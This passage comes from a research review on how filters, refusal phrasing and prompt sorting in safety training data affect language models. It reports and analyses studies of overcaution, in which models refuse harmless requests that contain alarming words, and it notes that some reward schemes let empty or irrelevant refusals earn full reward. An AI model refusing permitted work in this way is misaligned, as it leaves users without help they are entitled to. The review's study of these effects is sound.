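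Both developers also deleted traces that repeated themselves heavily. The Olmo team looked for sentences or paragraphs that occurred at least ten times and phrases that occurred at least 50 times. About 0.1% of the answers from QwQ-32B had this problem, sometimes when the final answer was correct. Most of these traces were probably stuck in a loop, but someone who solves a puzzle by trying every possibility may well write "That doesn't work" ten times. Requiring the repetitions to be close together would keep more of these exhaustive searches in the data.

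### Political phrases

NVIDIA audited its generated data and found that some teacher models occasionally wrote reasoning traces and answers that implicitly aligned with "specific political entities" or promoted nationalistic narratives. It then removed every trace that matched a set of keywords and regular expressions, such as "our nation/party [...]" and "our values". The Olmo team likewise removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

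If a teacher model uses "our party" when discussing government policy, the text is probably written from someone's point of view, which is a reason to suspect slant. But the phrase also appears in restaurant bookings ("our party of six"), "our nation" is common in speeches that a student might ask a model to summarise, and a company's mission statement is likely to contain "our values".

Mathematics may be an even bigger problem. NVIDIA applied its filtering pipeline to all subjects, and "Now we substitute our values into the formula" is a normal sentence in a worked solution. If the actual pattern is as short as the published example, it deletes that solution as well as nationalist text. The full patterns may require other words nearby, which would prevent many of these mistakes.

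One match removes a whole trace, so long traces are more likely to be removed, just as long pages were under C4's word list. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so the filter would remove a larger share of difficult mathematics than of easy mathematics. Restricting the filter to political requests would avoid this, but it would miss any slant in responses to other requests.

The filter's recall may be a more serious weakness. A teacher can take a government's side in the third person, leave out an inconvenient event or describe a disputed territory's status as settled, all without writing "our". NVIDIA described the slant as implicit, which makes it hard to find by matching phrases. The filter also misses traces that avoid a subject altogether. Even deleting the right examples may not be enough. The Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* found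 that removing the examples judged most responsible for a broad behaviour often worked no better than removing random ones.

The description of NVIDIA's filter gives no count of deleted traces and no comparison between models trained with and without it. The descriptions of the name filters in Tülu 3 and Apertus also lack both. The developers may be right that these filters help, but they have published only their reasons for using them, not measurements of their effect on a model.

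The Apertus developers did run such a comparison for two other filters. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on several versions of the Tülu 3 data and averaged its results on 13 benchmarks. Removing benchmark questions barely changed the average (0.442 to 0.443), but also removing data with unsuitable licences lowered it to 0.417. On one strictly scored version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 51% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, while on a more lenient version it fell from 54% to 39%. The strict score probably fell further partly because the model had lost examples of the expected answer format. Filtering instruction data can therefore have large and uneven effects, although a licence filter removes whole datasets and a name filter usually removes scattered rows.

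### Checking a classifier against volunteers

A second check by a model, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, could reduce false matches here too. To find requests about politically sensitive subjects in China, *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek R1, searched large collections of Reddit and Twitter posts for keywords, then used GPT-4o to keep only the posts that were actually about China. The study was choosing test questions, not training data, but the same second step could tell whether "party" means a political party or a group of people.

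The Apertus team went further to separate ideologically controversial requests from the rest. It gave a language model written instructions for scoring each request from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the answer didn't depend on anyone's ideology, as with a multiplication problem, and a 3 meant that ideology would shape the core of the answer. Before labelling the whole collection, the team tested four models with four versions of the instructions against 800 labels from volunteers at two Swiss universities. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, add that the volunteers worked in a web application built for the purpose. The team used their labels only to evaluate and calibrate the models and instructions, because labelling everything by hand would have taken too long.

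Accuracy ranged from 59% to 73%, depending on the model and the instructions. Qwen3-32B scored highest, but it reached only 67% with other instructions, so the wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. The team could hardly have known this without the volunteers. The best versions of two other models reached 72%, so Qwen3-32B's lead could easily be due to chance.

The classifier's accuracy was only 73%, but the volunteers often disagreed with each other too. They were unanimous on 52% of the requests, and pairs of volunteers agreed 66% of the time. On average, 83% of the volunteers sided with the majority. This suggests that the classifier was less reliable than a typical volunteer, though the 83% is slightly inflated because each volunteer's own label counts towards the majority. Some of the errors occur because the category is unclear. People differ, for example, on whether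 a question about school mental health services is ideological.

Accounts differ on what the team did with the labels. Coles and colleagues describe the step as filtering for instruction tuning. *Apertus* places it in the later alignment stage and says the classifier sorted requests between two training procedures and deleted none. The technical report is more detailed and gives the resulting numbers, so it is probably the better guide. After the team added some requests from other sources, the collection contained 72,698 controversial requests and 380,537 others.

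An existing reward model scored answers to the uncontroversial requests for general quality. Qwen3-32B scored answers to the controversial ones against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles that includes neutrality and respect for cultural diversity. A classification error therefore changes the standard used to judge an answer. The published examples of controversial requests include a misspelled question about how the Russian conflict could end, which clearly belongs there, and a request to flood forums with false health information about vaccines. The second request is more harmful than ideological, but misclassifying it may do little damage because the charter also includes refusing harmful requests.

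## Refusals in safety data and the words that trigger them

Most safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the refusals tend to sound alike. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in several datasets by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number of two-word sequences. The result was 20.5% for ordinary instruction answers but only 4.8% for WildJailbreak, one of the safety datasets in the Olmo 3 mix, and 10.3% and 15.2% for two other safety datasets. The paper also found more false refusals as the share of safety data rose, but its measure of false refusals was already 63% for a model trained without safety data, so it is hard to interpret.

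This repetition makes refusals easy to find with a list of phrases. It may also teach a model to refuse whenever a prompt contains an alarming word.

### XSTest

The usual test for false refusals is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others use a violent figure of speech, ask for the definition of a crime or drug, or concern violence in a video game. It also has 200 harmful questions that differ from the harmless ones as little as possible, such as one about killing a person instead of a Python process. These help identify models that do well on the harmless questions only because they answer everything.

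Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. It partly refused another 21.6%, for instance by declining and then helping anyway. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as a game or a film. Without the system prompt, its overall rates fell to 14% for full refusals and 15.6% for partial ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attributed these failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. But they tested only finished models and couldn't trace the reaction to anything in the training data.

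Some newer open models rarely make false refusals on XSTest. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) reports false refusal rates of 2.0% for Qwen3-8B and 0.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. But they also gave unsafe answers to 26% and 58% of the prompts in three sets of harmful requests, so they may refuse few requests of any kind. Both models are small, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest commercial assistants. XSTest has also been public since 2023, so developers can train on similar questions.

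### Detecting refusals by their wording

Röttger and colleagues read all the answers themselves because refusals take so many forms. That is slow, so many researchers search for set phrases instead. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) publish a typical list of 13 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I apologize", "As an AI" and "I cannot". They counted an answer as a refusal if it started with one of these or a variation.

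As in the WizardLM data, not every apology is a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) cites a reply to a medical question that begins "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort" and then gives advice. Llama 2's partial refusals are similarly hard to classify. When asked about killing time at an airport, the model declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time.

A list can also miss real refusals, as *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports for some of the ways its models declined. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with "it's important to note that" and never gets to any substance, or if it stays on a harmful topic but leaves out everything a person could act on. Small differences in wording can also cause a list to miss refusals. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest were versions of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which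 doesn't start with any of the 13 phrases.

How often these failures occur depends on the models. For Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models to requests for toxin designs. The researchers compared the agreed labels with three automatic methods:

| Method | Precision for refusals | Recall for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 93.0% | 56.4% |
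| GPT-4o | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Small model trained to judge refusals | 87.0% | 92.6% |

The phrase list found 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged four other answers. Most of the 41 it missed declined indirectly.

Phrase matching did much better on answers to XSTest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it agreed with human judges on 90.0% of answers, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier that recognises refusals. Both figures are probably a little high, because the comparison left out answers on which the judges disagreed with each other. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on XSTest, citing an earlier check against three annotators and arguing that the results are easier to reproduce than those of a commercial model. But it also reports that for a base model, which hasn't yet learned the stock phrases, phrase matching found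 refusals in 0.4% of answers, while another classifier found them in 3.2%.

These results probably differ because a list works well for models that refuse in the listed phrases. The 32 models in the toxin study came from many developers and presumably worded their refusals in more varied ways. A list that works for one model may therefore not work for another. To avoid this problem, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge answers to XSTest, with instructions to count as refusals any polite explanations that redirect the user.

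### The refusal sentence and the explanation

A typical answer in a safety dataset combines a stock refusal with an explanation of why the request is harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested which of the two causes false refusals. They used four base models so that earlier instruction tuning couldn't affect the result, and trained each on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples.

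A larger Llama model first rewrote the 256 safety answers into a common format, with one refusal sentence followed by at least two sentences of explanation. Kim and Kim then made two more versions with the same requests, one with only the refusal sentences and one with only the explanations. For a request about making counterfeit money, the explanation-only answer states that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties. It gives the user no help, but doesn't contain "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

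A list of refusal phrases would not have worked for comparing these models, because one had learned to refuse without using them. Kim and Kim instead used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and instructed it to count partial refusals as refusals. Its labels agreed closely with human evaluators' labels (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). WildGuard reached only 0.60 on the same answers.

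The table shows how often each model answered the harmless XSTest questions:

| Base model | Refusal and explanation | Refusal only | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 56% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 44% | 50% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 31% | 65% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts refused and recommended caution around balloons. The one trained on explanations gave instructions.

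Leaving out the refusal sentence had little effect on safety. No model in the table complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of two harmful sets. On one set, the Llama model's compliance rate rose from 2% to 6% and the Mistral model's from 0% to 6%, so the change may have made them slightly less safe. But with GPT-5.1 as the judge, their rates without the refusal sentence were only 2% and 0%. The Llama and Mistral models trained on explanations also resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, about as well.

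Length doesn't explain the difference. Kim and Kim cut the explanations to one sentence, nearly as short as the refusals, and models trained on these still answered far more harmless questions than models trained on refusals alone. The pattern also held for models with up to 72 billion parameters and for training sets with up to 2,048 safety examples.

The Llama model answered 80% of the harmless questions with explanations that named the requested action, compared with 66% with generic ones about "this kind of behavior". The specific explanations may have made it easier to learn what was wrong with a request, but they also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests.

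Further variants suggest that the problem comes largely from the fixed opening. When every explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing, the Llama model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, not much better than the 39% with a real refusal. When Kim and Kim used 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55%. Moving the original refusal to the end of the answer raised the rate from 39% to 60%.

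A plausible explanation is that a language model writes from left to right, so if every safety answer in training starts the same way, an alarming word can be enough to trigger that opening, and the model then continues as those answers did. Consistent with this, the Llama model was more certain of its first word after training with the refusal sentence, both on harmful prompts and on prompts that only sounded alarming. Kim and Kim also checked which word in each of 79 XSTest questions most affected that certainty. It was the alarming word in 48 questions after training with refusals, while after training with explanations only, it was a word that carried the question's meaning in 78.

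Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, reached a similar result by another method. They fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 general and 200 safety examples, and in one version put a short reflection on the request before the stock refusal. With reflections written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 64%, and still answered none of the harmful ones. Keeping the stock refusal in the data but placing it after some reasoning seems to prevent much of the over-refusal.

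When only half of its safety training examples included a reflection, a smaller Llama model wrote that it is "generally not recommended to kill a Python process" and suggested restarting the computer. This answer contains none of the usual refusal phrases, so phrase matching would count it as help. Si and colleagues used both phrase matching and human evaluation.

Both studies used few safety examples and no reinforcement learning. Commercial assistants go through much more post-training, which could make the effect smaller or larger.

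### Refusals tied to a single word

Kim and Kim also tested whether a refusal sentence can make a model more likely to refuse prompts containing a particular word. Each of their 256 harmful requests contained "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". They made five variants of the version with explanations only, one for each word, adding a stock refusal only to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained that word. They then gave each resulting model 50 harmless prompts per word. The table shows the share each model answered.

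| Refusals added for | Drug prompts | Kill prompts | Money prompts | Steal prompts | Shoot prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No word | 80% | 82% | 60% | 64% | 88% | 75% |
| Drug | **70%** | 86% | 42% | 70% | 88% | 71% |
| Kill | 80% | **76%** | 42% | 64% | 88% | 70% |
| Money | 86% | 80% | **36%** | 64% | 88% | 71% |
| Steal | 86% | 84% | 42% | **52%** | 90% | 71% |
| Shoot | 80% | 80% | 42% | 64% | **72%** | 68% |

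For every word, the model trained on refusals with that word had the lowest rate. If the refusals had no word-specific effect, the chance of this for all five words would be (1/5)⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The requests and explanations were identical in all the variants, so this is strong evidence that each model learned to associate the refusal sentence with the word.

The size of the effect is less certain, because each prompt counts for two percentage points and the drop for "kill" amounts to three prompts. A model answered about 11 percentage points fewer of the prompts containing its own word than the other four variants did on average.

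The results for "money" are odd. Kim and Kim describe performance on the other words as comparable, but compliance with money prompts fell from 60% to 42% even in the four variants where no money example had a refusal. Adding refusals to the money examples lowered compliance by only another six points. Perhaps the harmless money prompts were already borderline, so any stock refusals in the data were enough to make the model refuse them. If so, the refusals have a general effect as well as one tied to the word.

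### From a phrase filter to false refusals

A phrase list can influence training when developers use it to select refusals. Suppose a teacher model answers a set of harmful requests, and a script keeps only the answers containing a stock phrase and discards the rest as failed refusals. Applied to the answers in the toxin study, this filter would keep 53 real refusals and discard 41 that were worded differently. The new model would then learn almost entirely from the format that increased false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment.

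There is good evidence that the format of refusals in training data affects the model, but the filter's effect on that format is inferred from how such a script works. None of these studies compared a model trained on refusals chosen by phrase with one trained on a random sample of refusals from the same pool. The harm would also depend on the teacher model, because if it always refuses in the same words, the filter has no differently worded refusals to discard.

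In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write refusals to harmful political prompts and kept those that WildGuard recognised as refusals. This left 8,009 prompts (19.88%) without an accepted refusal. A filter that dropped these prompts would probably remove some of the most useful examples, since the model is least inclined to refuse them.

One of the repairs attached a refusal borrowed from another prompt. The borrowed refusal had to contain a typical refusal phrase and share few words with its original request, so the rule selected generic refusals. In one comparison, where the models also trained on harmless examples with answers from an outside dataset, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% without this repair and 25.2% with it. When Qwen3-8B had written those answers itself, the rates were 5.2% without the repair and 4.4% with it. The repair also added thousands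 of refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their wording.

Using the same phrase list to evaluate the finished model would make matters worse. A model that declines harmful requests by explaining the danger would appear to comply with them, and a developer might add stock refusals to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Another remedy keeps the refusals and adds harmless requests that contain alarming words, paired with helpful answers. Words like "kill" or "shoot" then appear in the training data before helpful answers as well as before refusals.

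López-Ávila and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. After training on refusals alone, one version refused 84.75% of the manipulative prompts, up from 9.47%. It also refused 74% of the harmless XSTest questions, up from 2%, although all the refusals in its training data were about politics.

To counter this, the researchers generated 12,175 harmless prompts of 18 types. WildGuard removed 157 that it classified as harmful and another 63 for which Qwen3-8B hadn't given a helpful answer, leaving 11,955. On these examples, training kept the model's predictions close to those it had made before any safety training, while the model learned the refusals in the normal way.

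The added prompts reduced false refusals compared with training on refusals alone, and worked better than general harmless examples from an outside dataset. The paper shows this only in a chart, with no exact figures in the text. Its safety results are contradictory. Unsafe answers also became rarer according to the text, but rose from near zero according to the chart's caption.

The improvement on XSTest also comes partly from training on the same types of question. The 18 types include all ten of XSTest's, which supply about three quarters of the added prompts. A model could learn to handle these types without getting much better at others.

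A second kind of harmless example more directly targets the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. The researchers turned harmful prompts into pairs on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful, such as a factual question about Australia's refugee policy and a request to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data cut false refusals on similar new prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. This is a good tradeoff for most assistants, though perhaps not where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

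The remedy that uses alarming words still depends heavily on a classifier. WildGuard labelled which prompts were harmless, which answers were helpful and, in the final test, which XSTest answers were refusals. A systematic error in WildGuard would therefore affect both the training data and the score. WildGuard agreed less closely with people in Kim and Kim's study, where many answers lacked stock phrases, which shows that it can be less accurate when a model declines in an unusual way.

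The two filters removed less than 2% of the prompts, but probably some of the most useful ones. A harmless prompt that WildGuard mistakes for a harmful one is a good example of what the model should learn to answer. The rejection rate was 0.8% for words with two meanings, 3.5% for political metaphors and about 6% for satire and journalistic exaggeration. The check on answers removed prompts that Qwen3-8B already refused, so the method can preserve the model's willingness to help but can't correct its existing false refusals.

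## Sorting prompts into safety categories

In that experiment, WildGuard only filtered the prompts. Many developers go further and sort prompts into categories that determine which answer, rule or reward trains the model, much as the Apertus team scored answers to controversial requests against a separate charter. Developers may sort prompts with a classifier, by hand, or simply by the dataset each prompt came from. If a prompt is put in the wrong category, the model is trained on it with an answer, rule or reward meant for a different kind of prompt.

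### Llama 2's two rewards

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the chat models that refused so many XSTest questions, describes an early version. Meta's researchers trained one reward model to score the safety of an answer (S) and another to score its helpfulness (H), both from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then used

reward = S, if the prompt has a safety tag or S is below 0.15

reward = H, otherwise

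before some rescaling and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The tag marks prompts that might lead to an unsafe answer. The threshold is a second check, for unsafe answers to prompts without a tag. On Meta's safety test set it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed nearly half of the unsafe answers.

Tagging a prompt can change which answer scores higher. In one example from the report, an answer explaining how a Ponzi scheme works and how its organisers set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Without a tag, the answer receives its helpfulness score, because 0.21 is above the safety threshold. With a tag, it receives its safety score. A refusal to help someone sell broken cars scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness. If a refusal of the Ponzi question had similar scores, the explanation would clearly win without the tag,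 but the refusal would clearly win with it. Meta regarded the Ponzi answer as unsafe, although an encyclopedia would contain much of the same information.

The formula ignores helpfulness for every tagged prompt, including harmless ones tagged by mistake. The safety model can also give a high score to a response that misunderstands the prompt. Meta's researchers asked several versions of the model what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The version trained without safety data at least described a dish, and scored 0.53 for safety. The version trained with the most safety data warned against sexual activities with a pan, and scored 0.92 for safety but only 0.07 for helpfulness.

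Those versions came from an experiment that kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and added up to 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score stayed the same. False refusals on ordinary prompts rose from one to eight (0.006% to 0.05%). But on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" recipe, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The experiment varied the amount of safety data, not the accuracy of the tags, so it can't show how many of these refusals came from sorting errors.

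Meta also used categories to produce example answers. Annotators labelled risky prompts by type, and each type had its own instruction. The instruction for criminal or fraudulent content was to refuse and say that the request violated the model's policy. The researchers recorded the answers, then trained the model on them without the instruction. When they put safety instructions before ordinary prompts, false refusals increased, and the model answered "Why do people think I like fried chicken?" with a lecture on stereotypes. So they limited the method to risky prompts and kept a new answer only if the safety model scored it higher than the original. This check wouldn't reliably catch a harmless prompt in the wrong category, because the safety model may well score the lecture higher.

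### Rules for refusing and complying

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a finer system from OpenAI, with three types of response. A hard refusal is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more sympathetic, for example towards someone who asks about methods of self-harm. For everything else, the model should comply. Prompts on the same topic can call for different types of response. Under the sample policy, the model should write a story in which a character commits suicide, but give a soft refusal to a user who wants to do so.

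An automatic system labelled the prompts, and a language model graded each answer on simple statements, such as whether it contained an apology or criticised the user. The total reward was

R = R_help + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R_help is the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model, φᵢ is mostly the estimated probability that a statement is true of the answer, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers fitted the weights so that the total would rank answers in the order the policy required. For a hard-refusal prompt, a clean refusal ranks highest and compliance lowest. For a comply prompt, a refusal is unacceptable. A harmless prompt in the hard-refusal group therefore rewards the model for refusing and penalises it for helping.

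Human annotators agreed with 85% of the automatic comply labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 96% of the soft-refusal labels. At these rates, they would disagree with about 700 (12%) of the labels on the 5,871 training prompts, including about 250 of the 2,537 hard-refusal labels. Some of the human labels may have been wrong too.

Even so, the trained model rarely refused harmless requests. When members of the research team evaluated it blind, it avoided false refusals on 97.0% of harmless prompts and avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of its answers. A model trained on human safety ratings scored 84.7% and 100%, respectively. That model used the human labels for the same prompts, so better sorting alone doesn't prevent false refusals. About half of the prompts in the automatic version called for compliance, which may have compensated for many of the sorting errors.

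In an earlier attempt with the human ratings, the resulting model refused every comply prompt in the evaluation, even though safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Only a third of the comply prompts in the training data had come with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. To fix this, Mu and colleagues added a badly rated refusal to every comply prompt.

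### A harmless prompt among the harmful ones

The hard-refusal group probably had so few errors because the researchers had assembled a set in which nearly half of the prompts belonged there. Ordinary requests contain far fewer harmful ones, which lowers a sorter's precision. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and that a sorter finds 90% of those but also flags 4% of the harmless ones:

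| | Safety stream | Ordinary stream |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless prompts | 380 | 9,120 |

Of the 830 prompts in the safety stream, 380 (about 46%) are misclassified. The ordinary stream has a much lower error rate, with 50 harmful prompts, or about 0.5% of its total. In a system like Llama 2's, the threshold on answers would catch about 27 of those 50 if all of them led to unsafe answers and the recall of 0.55 held.

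What the 380 harmless prompts teach the model depends on the reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, present a method called TARS that trains a model to reason about a request before answering. For harmless prompts, a general reward model scores the answer. For harmful prompts, OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful text, scores only the answer's harmfulness in several categories. If *m* is the highest of these scores, the reward is

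r = 1, if *m* is below 0.1

r = 1 − *m*, otherwise

provided the reasoning is in the right format. Asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the model can get full marks with "I'm sorry", with the irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet, or with an empty answer.

Suppose a sorter puts a question about killing a computer process in this stream. A correct explanation and a refusal both earn a reward of 1. TARS samples eight answers to each prompt and compares their rewards, so a tie doesn't train the model to prefer the explanation. If the word "kill" leads the moderation tool to give the explanation a harm score of 0.3, its reward drops to 0.7 and the refusal scores higher. A model that refuses all 830 prompts in the stream gets a perfect score, which a model that carefully distinguishes the 380 from the 450 can at best match.

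The 9,120 harmless prompts in the ordinary stream reward helpfulness, but they may not correct this habit. A sorter tends to flag harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so relatively few of them remain in that stream. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that refusals can then spread because training on one prompt also changes the answers to prompts the model represents as similar. In the paper's experiments, models trained to refuse toxic prompts also refused more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. Training on harmless prompts paired with refusals should make this worse, especially since a model can learn to associate refusals with a single word, as Kim and Kim found.

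TARS avoids most of this problem because it sorts prompts by dataset. Prompts from collections of attacks count as harmful, and prompts from UltraFeedback (ordinary instructions) and OR-Bench count as harmless. This takes little effort and is probably fairly accurate, but it depends on each collection containing what its makers intended.

The TARS experiments support the argument about unpenalized refusals. When Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon reached its maximum, the answers became much shorter, and the model refused harmless requests too. When they varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, higher shares made the model safer but also made it refuse more. Adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe. A sorter is most likely to misroute prompts like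 these, so each mistake also removes a useful example from the ordinary stream.

The researchers also tried using the general reward model for harmful prompts, so the choice of reward no longer depended on the category. The trade-off between safety and refusals was about as good as with separate rewards. They preferred separate rewards because these allowed a wider range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more.

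### Choosing the policy text

A prompt's safety category can also determine which policy a model reads while it produces training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this method, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models. Each prompt comes with a safety category, and software inserts the policy for that category before the prompt. A reasoning model works through the policy and writes an answer, and a reward model with access to the same policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains a model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. The reward model still has access to the policy in the later reinforcement learning stage.

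Sorting errors should do less damage here than in a system where the category directly requires a refusal. If the question about the computer process comes with the policy on violence, the model can read the policy, conclude that it doesn't apply and answer normally. An error may be more serious when it leaves out the policy that applies. For example, if a request for someone's home address comes with the policy on sexual content, the model doesn't get the relevant privacy rule. OpenAI reports that o1 gave fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals than the models it was compared with, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories.

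### Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

Judging a prompt by its apparent intent can still lead to opposite responses to the same question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the specifications of a circuit that ignites fireworks material. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that sounded like a technical exercise and refused the blunter one.

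Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, mainly judges the answer. One model scores its safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h × s

A serious violation makes *s* zero, so even a very helpful answer gets no reward. A minor violation lowers *s*, but not to zero. If a full answer to the misrouted question about the computer process has *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.9, its reward is 0.9. A bare refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 gets 0.1. Under the harm-only reward, both could get 1.

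However, *h* also includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing and a safe alternative. This lets the model score well on requests it should decline, but a polite refusal of a harmless question could also get a decent score if the grader misunderstood the question as well.

To test the method, the researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale than the other model's safe answers, partly because a bare refusal receives the lowest score.

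The gains for clearly harmless prompts, which matter most for misrouting, were small but significant. They fit the argument about unpenalized refusals. But the paper reports average helpfulness for these prompts, not how often each model wrongly refused, so the reduction in false refusals is hard to judge.

People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, but those models differ in much more than safety training.

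The new models' unsafe answers were usually less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The method can also make a model more cautious. When asked the technical-sounding fireworks question, GPT-5 declined to give specifications and offered general safety guidance instead.

Safe-completion training still depends on sorting prompts. Yuan and colleagues assume that every prompt has a category, such as "Privacy" or "Illicit Wrongdoing", and the policy for that category defines what counts as safe. The training also requires a way to decide which prompts are safety-related. Putting a harmless prompt in the wrong category does less harm than under refusal training, because a refusal no longer earns the full reward. But if the category brings in the wrong policy, the safety score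 *s* can still be wrong, and multiplying it by helpfulness doesn't correct the error.

### Refusal by topic and by degree of danger

Both the design of the categories and the accuracy of the classifier matter. If all drug-related prompts fall into one category and every answer in it is a refusal, nothing in that data teaches a model to distinguish a pharmacology question from a request for instructions to make a drug. Rule Based Rewards separates these cases by including categories within sensitive topics where the model should comply. Safe-completion training goes further by reducing the reward more for more serious violations.

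In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) looks for a similar difference in the behaviour of finished models. The paper tests political censorship with questions about eight subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, at four levels ranging from neutral to provocative. Frank reports that Chinese models refused even neutral factual questions such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", while a Phi-4 model from Microsoft refused only accusatory or provocative versions. The Chinese models thus seemed to refuse based on the topic, and Phi-4 based on how provocative the question was.

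The evidence for Phi-4 is thin. It refused none of the 32 English prompts and three or four of the 16 Chinese prompts. All 16 Chinese prompts were accusatory or provocative, so any refusal in Chinese had to be of a prompt like that. The contrast usefully describes two kinds of refusal, but a fair test would also need neutral prompts in Chinese.

Frank uses "routing" to mean a process inside the trained model that connects a recognised subject to a response, not a developer's sorting of prompts. Several results suggest that recognising a subject and refusing to discuss it are separate. Yi-1.5-9B, for instance, internally distinguished political prompts from others but refused none of the political ones in English. When Frank suppressed the internal signal for political sensitivity in four other models, refusals stopped. In three of them, the answers were mostly accurate or partly accurate.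 The fourth, Qwen3-8B, often substituted other events, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen.

These results fit the idea that post-training teaches a model how to respond to a subject it already recognises. But Frank infers this from behaviour and from changes to finished models, without access to their training data. Frank also acknowledges that other internal mechanisms could produce the same results. A model that refuses by topic may have learned to do so from prompts sorted by topic, or its developer may have deliberately decided that it should refuse every prompt on that topic.

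### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied a prompt sorter's errors while keeping everything else the same. In the closest experiment, Mu and colleagues varied the model that grades answers, using four sizes whose accuracy ranged from 44% to 94%. With less accurate graders, the trained model refused more harmless prompts, while its safety stayed about the same. Sorting errors might also push a model towards refusing, but a missorted prompt has every answer to it judged by the wrong standard, whereas a grading error affects only one answer.

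To test this directly, researchers could start with prompts whose categories people had carefully checked, move more and more of the harmless ones into the safety stream, train a model on each version and count its false refusals. They should move random harmless prompts in some versions and alarming-sounding ones in others, since real sorters mostly misplace the alarming-sounding ones. This would be practical at the scale of TARS, where each reinforcement learning run took only five to ten hours on four graphics cards.

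## When the examples are removed and the behaviour stays

In an Alignment Forum post on data filtering, Rosser and Lee (2026) describe an attempt to remove certain habits from a version of Olmo 3 by deleting the instruction data that seemed to teach them.

### Deleting examples from Olmo's instruction data

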